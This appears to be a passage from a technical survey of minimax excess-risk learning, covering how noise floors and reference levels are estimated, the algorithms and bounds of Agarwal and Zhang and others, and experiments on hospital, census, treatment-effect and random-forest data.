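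The margin can change the order of the groups. Konti and colleagues divided one of their datasets, the US adult health survey NHANES, into three groups by how much of the assessment each person had completed. The raw estimates fell as the number of recorded features rose, from 0.310 with 10 features to 0.272 with 13 and 0.266 with 20. Subtracting margins of 0.031, 0.029 and 0.014 gave reference levels of 0.279, 0.242 and 0.252. The group with 20 features had a higher reference level than the group with 13 because it was by far the largest and so had the smallest margin.

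### What errors in the level do

During training, the algorithm regularly multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's estimated excess risk, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Overestimating a group's best achievable risk makes its excess risk look too small, so the group gets too little weight. Underestimating it has the opposite effect.

Konti and colleagues proved that the raw estimate is, on average, no lower than the lowest loss the candidates could reach. This is because a model scored on new patients cannot be expected to beat the best model of its kind, which is also why the nine-patient average had a loss of 10 at hospital B instead of 9. Small groups are therefore likely to have levels that are too high, since their models learn from little data. The margin is meant to counter this and is larger for small groups. But Konti and colleagues proved only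 the direction of the average error, not its size, so the margin can also overcorrect.

If every level is wrong by the same amount, the error has no effect, since all the excesses shift together and no comparison between models changes. Konti and colleagues turned this observation into a bound. Let $r_P$ be the true level on a distribution $P$, let $\delta_P$ be the error of its estimate, and let $s$ be the largest of these errors minus the smallest. The model $\hat f$ that minimizes the largest estimated excess then satisfies

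$$\max_P \big[R_P(\hat f) - r_P\big] \;\le\; \min_f \max_P \big[R_P(f) - r_P\big] + s$$

For the two hospitals, the correct best achievable risks are 1 and 9. Estimates of 2 and 10 still lead to the best prediction, 21.5. Estimates of 1 and 10 make hospital B's excess look too small, so the prediction moves toward hospital A's average, to 21.33. The largest true excess then rises from 2.25 to 2.78. This increase of 0.53 is about half of the increase of 1 that the bound allows.

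Group DRO fits the same framework because comparing raw risks amounts to estimating every level as zero. The errors in those estimates have the same spread as the true levels, which is 8 for the two hospitals. So the bound is tighter for estimated levels only when their errors vary less across groups than the levels do. An upper bound does not determine which method performs better in a given case, but this one suggests that estimating levels will help when they differ widely across groups and there is enough data to estimate them.

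### Results with known and estimated levels

Konti and colleagues could measure the true excess on their synthetic data because they could calculate the noise floors to within about 0.002. The largest group had 4,000 patients and a floor of 1.01, and the smallest had 100 patients and a floor of 0.15. They trained one neural-network design with different objectives, using estimated floors to calculate the excess during training. Averaged over six runs, the highest excess in any group was 0.531 when they minimized average loss, 0.508 with group DRO and 0.387 with worst-case excess risk. Group DRO left the smallest group with an excess of 0.51, while the largest group, which had the highest raw loss, was within 0.02 of its floor.

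The results varied considerably between runs, and the gap between 0.508 and 0.387 is smaller than the standard deviation of the group DRO results (0.161). The advantage was clearer in a second design with three groups that had no tests in common. When the smallest group had 100 patients, the largest excess was 0.270 with group DRO and 0.124 with worst-case excess risk. When it had 30, the figures were 0.460 and 0.195. In a version of the first design with extreme imbalance (20,000 patients in the largest group and 30 in the smallest), the two objectives performed about equally, at 0.672 and 0.653. The smallest group had both the highest raw loss and the highest excess in that version, so both objectives prioritized it.

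These data suit the excess criterion because Konti and colleagues set the noise floors far apart and made the least predictable group the largest. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) varied how much the noise differed between groups in a simulated regression problem. As the noise floors moved apart, the worst-case excess risk of group DRO rose substantially, while that of minimax regret hardly changed.

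The pattern is much less clear on real medical data. The table compares the two objectives on three datasets, with the network design unchanged. Fed-Heart contains 920 patients from four hospitals, and the task is to predict heart disease. EMBED contains 128,680 breast-exam records, grouped by which images are available, and the task is to predict breast density. For NHANES, the task is to predict cardiovascular disease.

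| Dataset | Largest excess, group DRO | Largest excess, excess criterion | Largest raw loss, group DRO | Largest raw loss, excess criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 0.275 | 0.264 | 0.547 | 0.541 |
| Fed-Heart | 0.197 | 0.276 | 0.589 | 0.558 |
| EMBED | 0.177 | 0.165 | 1.049 | 1.057 |

The reference levels in NHANES lie within 0.04 of each other, so subtracting them changes little, and the two objectives give similar results. In Fed-Heart, training on excess loss gave a clearly higher excess. Konti and colleagues attribute this to unreliable reference levels in the smallest hospitals. For the Swiss hospital, with 123 patients, the margin lowered the estimate from 0.238 to 0.076.

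The excess figures for Fed-Heart are hard to interpret because the unreliable levels were also used to compute the scores. By raw loss, the excess criterion did better than group DRO. Bad levels cannot fully explain the excess figures, since a method that minimized the largest estimated excess should score well on that measure however wrong the estimates are. The small samples may have contributed, and so may the tuning, because Konti and colleagues chose the step size of the weight updates for every method by the largest raw loss on validation patients.

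They also redesigned NHANES by giving each group a separate set of features, which moved the levels further apart, to 0.323, 0.251 and 0.285. The excess criterion alone had a largest excess of 0.295, slightly worse than the 0.284 of the better of two group DRO variants. Adding the other part of their method, a set of "anchors" that pull together the network's internal representations of patients from different groups who have the same outcome, lowered the largest excess to 0.278. This was the only real-data setting in which the full method had the lowest excess of all the variants.

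The full method's largest raw loss on EMBED was 1.052, compared with 2.442 to 3.685 for published alternatives. But plain group DRO with the same network reached 1.049, so subtracting reference levels cannot account for the improvement.

### Estimating the noise floor from repeated labels

Cross-validation measures the risk that particular models achieve. We can estimate the noise floor without training a model by measuring how much outcomes vary among cases with the same inputs. For squared loss, if two such cases have independent outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the expected value of $(Y_1 - Y_2)^2$ is twice the noise variance. At hospital B, outcomes differ by 6 points in half of all pairs of patients and are equal in the rest, so the average squared difference is 18 and the noise variance is 9.

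Records rarely contain such pairs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that labels for the noise require a special setup, such as repeated measurements or several annotators per case. The repeats also have to capture the right source of variation. If hospital B assessed the same patient twice and got 26 both times, the difference would be zero, but the noise floor would still be 9, because the blood test does not show which patients will score 26.

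If a patient with certain readings is ill with probability $\eta$, the best classification rule errs with probability $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, and the noise floor for the error rate is the average of this number over all patients. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it by averaging $\min(c, 1-c)$ over soft labels $c$, which are probabilities instead of classes. The method needs neither a model nor the inputs, so a hospital could use it without sharing patient records. If the soft labels are exact, 10,000 of them give an estimate within 0.007 of the true floor with 95% probability.

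Exact soft labels are hard to get. The usual substitute is to ask several people and use the share who chose each class, but this makes the estimate of the best achievable risk too low on average. Suppose each annotator independently calls a case "ill" with probability 0.7, so the best achievable risk is 0.3. With three annotators, all agree 37% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. Otherwise the estimate is one third, so the average is 0.21. With one annotator, the estimate is always 0.

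Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that this bias is never upward and that it shrinks quickly for cases far from an even split. For a case with probability $\eta$ and $m$ labels, it is at most

$$\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{|2\eta - 1|\,m}$$

which is about 0.01 for $\eta = 0.7$ and 50 labels. For a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, divided into animals and other objects, the earlier bound allowed a bias of 0.557, and theirs allows 0.00276. Even this is more than five times the error rate of a strong classifier on the same images (0.0005), so it cannot establish whether the classifier has reached the floor.

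Distorted labels can instead make the estimate too high. In 2022, Ishida and colleagues concluded from these photographs that the best image classifiers had reached the noise floor or were about to. But the estimated floor was higher than one classifier's error rate, which is impossible if both refer to the same task. Ushio and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the soft labels coming from annotators who saw shrunken images, while the original labels effectively came from the full-size versions.

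Their remedy is isotonic calibration, which uses one ordinary label per case. It sorts the cases by soft label, then replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the ordinary labels. They proved that the estimate approaches the true floor as the number of cases grows, if the distorted soft labels rank the cases correctly. Calibration alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate. If half the cases are ill and the inputs perfectly separate ill from healthy cases, the floor is 0, but labeling every case 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and gives an estimate of 0.5.

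Jeong, Cardone and Dytso (2024), in *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier*, use soft labels to estimate how often the most accurate possible classifier would raise a false alarm. A hospital could use this estimate as a separate reference level if false alarms and missed cases are not equally serious.

With few annotators, the choice of estimator can determine the result. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied texts labeled by emotion, with an average of 3.41 annotators per text. With seven categories, estimates of the error floor ranged from 0.258 to 0.391, depending on the estimator. These estimates amounted to between 38% and 103% of a classifier's error, and the upper figure would mean that the classifier had a lower error than the best possible predictor. The only claim that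 met Inoshita's criteria was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. Disagreement also reflects both ambiguous texts and careless labeling, and the floor applies only to the annotators and guidelines that produced the labels.

These biases matter for the worst-case excess risk criterion because they can differ between sources. If two hospitals both have a floor of 0.3, but one has three opinions per case and the other has 50, the estimated floor is about 0.21 for the first and close to 0.3 for the second. Subtracting these estimates introduces a difference of about 0.09 between the excess risks of two equally noisy sources.

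Disagreement among models would be cheaper to collect than disagreement among people, but the two largely did not match in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), which compared them on two image collections with several annotators per image. On some images that divided the annotators, all the models gave the same answer.

When each case has a single label, people can instead compare it with the labels of its nearest neighbors, the cases with the most similar inputs. If neighbors often have different labels, the classes overlap and the best achievable risk is high. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested ways of estimating this risk on synthetic data with two classes, with 2,500 simulations per scenario. Nearest-neighbor estimates were the most accurate overall, but they needed at least 1,000 cases per class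 before 95% of the errors fell within a range of five percentage points. With four input features, they needed 2,500 per class. By comparison, the Swiss hospital in Fed-Heart has 123 patients and eight features.

### Measuring distance without estimating the level

Hastings and colleagues developed a method for squared loss that never computes the reference level as a separate number. It measures how much a correction $f(X)$, added to the model $h$, would lower the loss. For any single case, the reduction is

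$$(Y - h(X))^2 - (Y - h(X) - f(X))^2 = 2\,(Y - h(X))\,f(X) - f(X)^2$$

The term $Y^2$ has canceled, so the outcome appears only multiplied by a function of the inputs. In expectation, it can therefore give way to the conditional mean $m_P(X)$, and the noise drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[2(Y - h)f - f^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(m_P - h)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_P\big[(m_P - h - f)^2\big]$$

If any correction $f$ is allowed, the largest reduction in risk comes from $f = m_P - h$ and equals the mean squared distance between the model $h$ and the conditional mean $m_P$. If $h$ and $f$ range over the same linear class, $h + f$ can be any model in that class, so the largest reduction is the excess over the best-in-class risk. Hastings and colleagues choose the model that minimizes the largest reduction over all distributions and corrections. They call this quantity an adversarial moment violation because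 the moment $\mathbb{E}_P[(Y - h)f]$ would be zero for every $f$ if $h$ were the conditional mean.

For the original model at hospital A, a constant correction $c$ lowers the loss by $-4c - c^2$ on average. The best correction is $-2$, which lowers it by 4. At hospital B the reduction is $2c - c^2$, with a maximum of 1 at $c = 1$. These maximum reductions equal the excess risks found earlier, and calculating them did not require either noise variance.

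With a finite sample, the estimate again includes some of the noise, because the best correction also fits the sample's random variation. With nine patients at hospital B, the largest reduction averages 2 instead of 1. The added amount is $\sigma^2/n$, so it is larger for noisy sources and small samples. Hastings and colleagues penalize large corrections and large models, and prove a bound for the penalized version. For linear models, the bound is loose, limiting the largest squared distance to 16 times the smallest possible value, plus terms for approximation error and sample size.

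The method must find the best correction for each distribution, which in general takes as much work as training a separate model on each. For linear models, a formula gives the corrections directly. For neural networks, Hastings and colleagues train one additional network that takes the group as an input and produces the corrections for all groups.

In their 2024 experiments, they compared the moment method with group DRO and minimax regret. One test used synthetic groups whose conditional means followed one of two parabolas, 1 unit apart, with much more noise around the lower one. Group DRO's fit shifted toward the lower parabola, while the other two methods' fits were halfway between the two. The second test used celebrity photographs in four groups defined by hair color and sex. On a noisy version of the data, the largest regret in accuracy was 28.9 percentage points for group DRO and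 10.0 for each of the other methods. On the standard version, the moment method's largest regret was 13.3 points, compared with 10.0 for the others, and its average accuracy was about three points lower.

Its main advantage over minimax regret was speed. Training on the standard photographs took about 7.5 hours, compared with 12.5 for minimax regret and 4.8 for group DRO. Training the four separate models that supplied the reference levels took 7.5 of the 12.5 hours.

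## Training one model to keep its largest excess risk small

Once each distribution has a reference level, the remaining task is to find the single model whose largest excess over those levels is smallest. Agarwal and Zhang turn this into a series of ordinary fitting problems in which some records have more weight than others.

Their method starts from $n$ records $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from the training distribution. To imitate another distribution $P$, it gives each record a weight $w_P(z_i)$, which states how much more common such records are under $P$ than in the training data. The average weighted loss then estimates the risk on $P$:

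$$\hat R_P(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_P(z_i)\,\ell(z_i, f)$$

With three hospitals of equal size, for example, A's records get a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 0 when $P$ is hospital A. The method fits the best model for each distribution, uses its weighted loss as the reference level, and looks for the model that minimizes the largest difference:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \Big[\hat R_P(f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \hat R_P(g)\Big]$$

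### A game between weights and models

Agarwal and Zhang solve this problem as a game between two players. One player spreads a total weight of 1 over the distributions, and the other chooses a model. All distributions start with equal weight, and each round has three steps:

1. Fit the model that minimizes the weighted sum of the estimated risks.
2. Measure this model's excess risk on every distribution.
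3. Multiply each distribution's weight by $e^{\eta \cdot \text{excess}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Because the weights are fixed during the first step, the reference levels matter only afterwards, when they influence which distributions gain weight.

This example adds a hospital C to the two earlier hospitals. Patients average 20 at A, 23 at B and 24 at C, and the noise variances are 1, 9 and 1. The model predicts the same number for every patient, the samples are so large that sampling error is negligible, and $\eta = 0.1$. The best prediction for any set of weights is the weighted average of 20, 23 and 24.

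| | Weights of A, B, C | Fitted prediction | Excess at A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 22.33 | 5.44, 0.44, 2.78 |
| Round 2 | 0.42, 0.26, 0.32 | 22.06 | 4.24, 0.89, 3.77 |
| Start of round 3 | 0.46, 0.20, 0.34 | 21.95 | 3.81, 1.10, 4.19 |

In the first round A has the largest excess, so its factor is $e^{0.544} = 1.72$, compared with 1.05 for B and 1.32 for C. The new weights move the prediction down toward A. After the second round the prediction is slightly too low and C has the largest excess, so C's weight will grow faster than A's. The ideal prediction is 22, where A and C both have an excess of 4. The corresponding weights are one half for A, one half for C and zero for B.

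If the third step used raw risks, as group DRO does, B would have the largest factor in the first round because of its noise. B's weight would rise to 0.43. Over many rounds, the prediction would approach 22.83, where the risks at A and B are equal.

The game produces a mixture of the models from all $T$ rounds, and a user can pick one of them at random for each prediction. If the loss is convex, averaging their predictions is at least as good. For $m$ distributions, losses between 0 and 1 and record weights of at most $B$, the mixture's largest excess on the sample is within

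$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{T}}$$

of the smallest possible value. (The published proposition omits the smallest possible value, but its proof includes it.) With three equally large hospitals, $B$ is 3, and bringing this gap below 0.05 takes about 15,800 rounds. Every round requires a complete fit to all the records. Agarwal and Zhang suggest $n^2$ rounds, so that the error from stopping early is no larger than the error from having a finite sample. For 10,000 records that would be 100 million fits.

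For losses that are smooth and strongly convex, such as squared loss in a typical linear regression, Mo and colleagues have a faster algorithm. Each round computes the weights by solving a small quadratic problem instead of multiplying them by a factor. The problem uses the current excesses and the directions in which each group would move the model. Each round multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most a fixed factor below 1. If the loss curves ten times as much in its most curved direction as in its least curved, that factor is $9/11$, and 50 rounds reduce the squared distance to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial value.

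### How well the fitted model does on new data

The game minimizes the largest excess on the sample. Agarwal and Zhang's main theorem bounds the largest excess on the distributions themselves. It assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and change smoothly with the prediction, and that the list of distributions is finite. Let $B_P$ be the largest record weight for distribution $P$ and $s_P^2$ the mean squared weight. With high probability, the following holds for every $P$ at once:

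$$\text{Excess}_P(\hat f) \;\le\; \min_{f}\max_{Q}\,\text{Excess}_Q(f) \;+\; C\,\max_{Q}\left[\sqrt{\frac{s_Q^2\, d}{n}} + \frac{B_Q\, d}{n}\right]$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $d$ measures the richness of the model class and grows with the logarithm of the number of distributions. If a hospital supplies a share $p$ of the records, its records have weight $1/p$, so $s_Q^2$ and $B_Q$ both equal $1/p$. Both terms then depend on $pn$, the number of records from that hospital. The hospital with the fewest records therefore determines the bound for all of them.

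All the weighted averages are close to the risks they estimate, so for both the fitted model and the ideal model, the largest excess risk on the sample is close to the true largest excess risk. The fitted model's largest excess on the sample is no higher than the ideal model's, because the method minimizes this quantity. The fitted model's true largest excess can therefore be higher than the ideal model's by at most the sum of the sampling errors, which is the last term of the bound.

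A similar bound holds for group DRO, with raw risk in place of excess risk. The two bounds differ most when a single model $f^*$ is best on every distribution. The bound on the fitted model's risk on $P$ is then $R_P(f^*)$ plus sampling error under the excess criterion, but $\max_Q R_Q(f^*)$ plus sampling error under group DRO. If two distributions have the same mean but variances of 1 and 9, the bound for the less noisy one is about 1 under the excess criterion and about 9 under group DRO.

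This comparison of upper bounds doesn't prove that group DRO does worse, and with unlimited data both criteria would give the common mean. But a direct calculation shows a difference in small samples, such as 100 records from each of the two hospitals. The noisier hospital almost always has the highest raw risk, so the group DRO prediction is that hospital's sample average, and the other hospital's records go unused. The expected squared error is $9/100 = 0.09$. The excess criterion gives the midpoint of the two sample averages, with an expected squared error of $(0.01 + 0.09)/4 = 0.025$. Weighting each record by the inverse of its noise variance would reduce the error to 0.009, so neither criterion makes the best use of the data when the hospitals share a mean.

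### Why differences of losses are easier to estimate

Excess risk is an average difference between two models' losses on the same records, and these differences often vary much less than the losses themselves. Among the younger patients at hospital B, five in six score 20 and the rest score 26, so the best prediction is 21. A model that predicts 21.1 has a loss of 1.21 on the patients who score 20 and 24.01 on the others, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. Subtracting the best model's loss on the same patient leaves 0.21 or −0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.45. As the model gets closer to the best one, the differences shrink, but the losses still vary because of the noise.

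Agarwal and Zhang use this to prove a stronger bound for squared loss, with outcomes and predictions between −1 and 1. Writing $f_P$ for the best model in the class, the difference between the two losses factors as

$$(f - y)^2 - (f_P - y)^2 = (f - f_P)(f + f_P - 2y)$$

The second factor is at most 4 in size, so the squared difference is at most $16(f - f_P)^2$. The proof then relies on $f$ being close to $f_P$ whenever the excess of $f$ is small. This is true if the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of two of its models, but it can fail otherwise. If the class contains only the predictions 0.4 and 0.6 and the true mean is 0.5, both models have an excess of zero, yet they are 0.2 apart.

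Let $E^*$ be the smallest achievable worst-case excess. For convex classes, the bound is

$$\text{Excess}_P(\hat f) \;\le\; E^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{E^* B\,d}{n}} + \frac{B\,d}{n}\right)$$

If one model is best on every distribution, $E^*$ is zero and the bound falls in proportion to $1/n$, so a hundred times as many records make it a hundred times smaller, apart from logarithmic factors. Otherwise, the middle term falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the same increase in records makes it ten times smaller. Mo and colleagues derive a bound of the same form and also attribute the fast rate to groups that share a best model.

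Agarwal and Zhang contrast their result with an example in which the worst-case risk of group DRO approaches its ideal value no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The example has two sources with equal noise of ±1 and means one unit apart, so they do not share a best model. Working through the same example with the excess criterion gives the same slow rate. If sampling error raises both sample averages by 0.1, both methods predict a point 0.1 above the ideal one, so the largest excess is 0.36 instead of 0.25 and the largest risk is 1.36 instead of 1.25. Reducing the sampling error to 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many records, but both gaps shrink only from 0.11 to about 0.01. The fast rate therefore depends on a shared best model, and this example does not show an advantage to subtracting the reference levels.

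### Distributions that are harder to learn

In the bounds so far, the distribution with the least data determines the error term for all the others. Agarwal and Zhang's rescaled version divides each distribution's excess risk by a number $c_P$ before taking the maximum. For squared loss and a convex class, $c_P$ is the largest record weight $B_P$. In the more general case, $c_P$ is the root mean square of the record weights plus $B_P/\sqrt{n}$, which the method calculates from the data.

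Suppose hospital A supplies 80% of the records and hospital B 20%, so their records have weights 1.25 and 5. If the same model is best for both hospitals, the original bound on excess risk is proportional to $5d/n$ at both. With rescaling, the bound is still proportional to $5d/n$ at B but drops to $1.25d/n$ at A, so B's small share of the records no longer weakens the guarantee for A's patients.

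Rescaling favors the hospital with more records when the hospitals need different models. With averages of 20 and 23, minimizing the larger of the two rescaled excesses gives a prediction of 21 instead of 21.5. The excess falls from 2.25 to 1 at A and rises from 2.25 to 4 at B, the small hospital. B has a higher excess only because it supplied fewer records, which may be the opposite of what someone using a worst-case criterion wants.

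### Learning the reference levels during training

The repeated fits to all the records make the original algorithm slow. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace them with small steps on fresh records. Their method maintains one shared model, one weight per distribution, and one separate learner per distribution. In each round it does the following:

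1. Draw one record from each distribution.
2. Move each separate learner a small step in the direction that lowers its loss on the record from its own distribution.
3. Move the shared model a small step in the direction that lowers the weighted sum of its losses on all the records.
4. For each distribution, subtract the separate learner's loss from the shared model's loss on the same record. Increase the distribution's weight exponentially with this difference, then rescale the weights.

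The separate learner's current risk is the reference level, which changes during training. To reduce random variation, the method averages the learner's parameters over all rounds so far, giving later rounds less weight because their steps are smaller.

The moving level is too high on average, because a learner in training has not yet reached the best-in-class risk. If the risks are convex functions of the model's parameters, this bias after $t$ rounds is at most

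$$\frac{DG\,(3 + \ln t)}{4(\sqrt{t+1} - 1)}$$

in expectation, where $D$ measures the size of the set of allowed parameters and $G$ limits how steep the loss can be. For $DG = 1$ the limit is 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.031 after 10,000.

The early weights are therefore unreliable, but learning the reference levels does not change the rate at which the final model improves, apart from logarithmic factors. When a bias falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, its average over the first $t$ rounds does too. The randomness of single records would cause an error of about this size even if the method knew the true reference levels. The proof covers linear models with a convex loss but not neural networks, whose risks are not convex in their parameters.

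Zhang and colleagues also describe a simpler version that works in separate stages, first training the separate learners, then estimating their risks, and then training the shared model. To bring the worst-case excess to within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value on $m$ distributions, it needs on the order of $m \log m / \epsilon^2$ records, so halving the permitted error takes four times as many. Any group DRO method needs at least the order of $m/\epsilon^2$ records, so estimating the levels multiplies the data required by at most a constant times $\log m$, compared with the best possible group DRO method. The disadvantage of separate stages is that users must fix the number of rounds in advance. When Zhang and colleagues ran the last stage longer than planned, the largest excess stopped falling and in places rose slightly, while the method with moving levels kept improving.

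Maintaining $m$ extra learners takes memory and computing time. When $m$ is very large, Zhang and colleagues suggest subtracting the risk of a single reference model for all the distributions, such as the model with the lowest average risk.

### Experiments with unequal label noise

In their 2023 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers with logistic loss on synthetic and real data. For the synthetic data, they created six distributions with 1,000 inputs each and similar but not identical rules for the correct label. They flipped 5% of the labels in the first distribution, 10% in the second, and so on up to 30% in the sixth. The real data were census records of 48,842 people from the Adult dataset, divided into six groups by race and sex. The classifiers predicted whether a person's income exceeded a threshold.

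The table gives the time that the stochastic method and Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm took to reach the same largest excess.

| Data | Target for the largest excess | Stochastic method | Repeated fits to all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.05 | 255.0 seconds | 1,470.5 seconds |
| Adult | 0.03 | 20.4 seconds | 141.6 seconds |

The stochastic method was between five and seven times as fast, and it had no need to store the training data.

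Training with the excess criterion gave lower risk on the four least noisy synthetic distributions than a stochastic algorithm for group DRO that used the same number of records. Group DRO gave lower risk on the two noisiest, where 25% and 30% of the labels were wrong, and did slightly better on the three high-risk groups in the census data. It also learned more per second because it does not train separate learners.

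These results are what each criterion should produce, but they do not show which model is more useful. Zhang and colleagues scored the models against labels that included the flips, which would be the wrong measure if the flips represented clerical errors.

A further set of experiments used different numbers of records per distribution. The basic method draws one record from each distribution per round, so it has to stop when the smallest source runs out. Zhang and colleagues' weighted version avoids wasting the remaining records. It multiplies each distribution's excess by

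$$p_i = \frac{1/\sqrt{n_{\min}} + 1}{1/\sqrt{n_{\min}} + \sqrt{n_{\min}/n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of records from distribution $i$ and $n_{\min}$ is the smallest such number. In the census data, the largest group had 26,656 training records and the smallest had 364, so an excess in the largest group counted about 6.2 times as much. This resembles Agarwal and Zhang's rescaling and involves the same trade-off between large and small groups. On synthetic data with between 5,000 and 30,000 records per distribution, the weighted version had lower risk than the basic one on the five larger distributions and almost the same risk on the smallest. The improvement was greater where there were more records. The smallest distribution was also the noisiest in this test, so it cannot separate the effect of size from that of noise.

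### Hospitals outside the training data

A model often has to work at hospitals that contributed no records. Mo and colleagues treat the $K$ groups in the data as a random sample from a larger population of groups and bound the worst excess over that whole population. When the best models differ between groups, the sampling error in their bound is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log K}{n_{\min}}} + \left(\frac{d\,\log(K/d)}{K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

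where $d$ again measures the richness of the model class. The first term falls as the smallest group gets more records. The second falls only as the number of groups grows, because more records from the same hospitals reveal nothing about an unusual hospital that is missing from the data. The number $\alpha$ describes how rare groups close to the worst case are. Ignoring logarithms, halving the second term takes twice as many groups if $\alpha = 1$ and four times as many if $\alpha = 2$.

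Mo and colleagues tested the method on records from 100 kidney transplant centers in the United States, covering 41,799 patients whose transplant had failed or who had died. Each center had between 210 and 1,255 patients. A linear model predicted the time until failure or death from facts about the patient and the donor, such as age, diabetes and how long the kidney was kept cold. They set aside 100 patients per center for testing and repeated the procedure 30 times.

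On the original data, the largest excess risk was similar for the excess criterion, group DRO, the maximin effect and ordinary regression on the pooled records, with pooled regression doing slightly better than the rest. The coefficients and noise levels differed between centers, but apparently not enough for a worst-case method to improve on pooled regression.

Mo and colleagues then altered the records of one center, chosen because its regression errors had the largest total. When they added random noise to its outcomes, the largest excess risk rose much faster for group DRO than for the other three methods. When they instead changed how strongly the inputs affected the outcome at that center, pooling and the maximin effect became considerably worse. The excess criterion was comparable to or better than the alternatives under both kinds of change. Using it is a reasonable precaution if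 some centers differ in these ways, but the evidence for its advantage comes from data that Mo and colleagues altered themselves.

### Treatment effects at several sites

Medical and social experiments often take place at several sites, and researchers want to predict how much a treatment will help different people elsewhere. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2024) applies the excess-risk criterion to this problem. The prediction target is the difference between a person's result with the treatment and without it. Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either gets the treatment or does not.

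A practical reason to subtract the noise floor is that researchers can estimate what remains from an experiment. The raw risk of a prediction also includes the variance of the individual effects among people with the same inputs. That variance depends on how each person's two possible results are correlated, which researchers generally cannot learn from the data. They therefore cannot compute the worst-case raw risk without further assumptions.

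Zhang, Huang and Imai assume that the average effects in the new population are a weighted average of those at the known sites, and that researchers know the new population's inputs. They prove that the model with the smallest worst-case excess is also a weighted average of the sites' models. If $\tau_s(x)$ is the average effect at site $s$ for people with inputs $x$, the weights minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_s q_s \tau_s(X)\Big)^2\Big] - \sum_s q_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tau_s(X)^2\big]$$

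over all non-negative weights $q_s$ that add up to 1, with expectations over the inputs of the new population. Only sites whose models are as far from the chosen one as any other site's can have positive weight. If three sites had constant effects of 20, 23 and 24, the weights would be one half, zero and one half, as in the game between the hospitals. Each site can fit its model with whatever method suits it and share only the model, so no patient records have to leave the site.

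In 2024 the researchers applied the method to experiments on small loans to poor households in Mexico, Mongolia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Morocco. They constructed 12 target populations by mixing the four sites in different proportions. They then compared the model trained on the excess-risk criterion with two others, one fitted to the pooled data and one trained to maximize the improvement over a baseline that predicts no effect for anyone.

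| Method | Largest mean squared error over the 12 targets | Target with the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Excess criterion | 563.68 | Mostly Mongolia |
| Pooled data | 963.35 | Mostly Mongolia |
| Improvement over a zero baseline | 4,878.23 | Mostly Morocco |

The excess criterion beat pooling on nine of the 12 targets. Pooling did better on the other three: the target with the same proportions as the data, the target dominated by Morocco (the largest site), and the target dominated by Morocco and Bosnia. The zero baseline did best only where Mongolia dominated, because effects there were closest to zero.

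The true effects are unknown, so Zhang, Huang and Imai scored each method against weighted averages of the sites' estimated effects. The comparison therefore relies on their assumption about new populations and does not account for errors in the sites' own models. They also left out worst-case raw risk, so the comparison does not test their argument that raw risk would be determined by the noisiest site.

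### Random forests

Freni and colleagues adapt random forests to worst-case criteria, including the largest excess risk. Each tree in a random forest divides the possible inputs into regions and predicts one number in each region. The simplest variant grows the trees in the usual way, then replaces these numbers with those that minimize the largest risk over the training distributions. Freni and colleagues proved for this variant that the new numbers approach their ideal values as the amount of data grows. Other variants also change how the trees divide the inputs.

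A 2025 test compared the adapted forest with an ordinary forest and with group DRO using a neural network. The simulated data came from three distributions that differed both in their inputs and in how the outcome depended on them. Over 100 runs, the squared distance between the fitted curve and the ideal one averaged 2.25 for the adapted forest, 6.97 for the ordinary forest and 11.88 for group DRO. The adapted forest minimized the largest raw squared error in this test, so the result supports using forests for worst-case problems but is not evidence for subtracting reference levels.

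A weighted average of separate forests, one per distribution, had a distance of 4.48. This method resembles the one for treatment effects, but its weights cannot vary with the inputs, which is a limitation when the inputs differ between distributions. For example, if hospital A treats mostly young patients and hospital B mostly old ones, a good shared model should rely mainly on A's records for the young and on B's for the old. Zhang, Huang and Imai avoid this problem by measuring every site's error on the inputs of one target population.

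## Weighting text sources in language-model training

A language model learns from a mixture of sources, such as web pages, encyclopedias and computer code, and its developers decide how much of the training text comes from each. The sources where the model's loss is highest may simply be the hardest to predict, so high loss alone is a weak reason to give them more weight.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, and its noise floor is the entropy of the source, which is higher when more continuations are plausible. Suppose a corpus contains only ten possible sentences: two equally likely restaurant reviews and eight equally likely news reports. A model that gives the reviews a total probability of $w$, and splits probability evenly within each source, has a loss of $\log(2/w)$ on reviews and $\log(8/(1-w))$ on news. Subtracting the noise floors, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and $\log 8 \approx 2.08$,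 gives excess losses of $-\log w$ and $-\log(1-w)$.

| Training objective | $w$ | Loss on reviews | Loss on news | Excess on reviews | Excess on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, with 10% reviews in the corpus | 0.1 | 3.00 | 2.18 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
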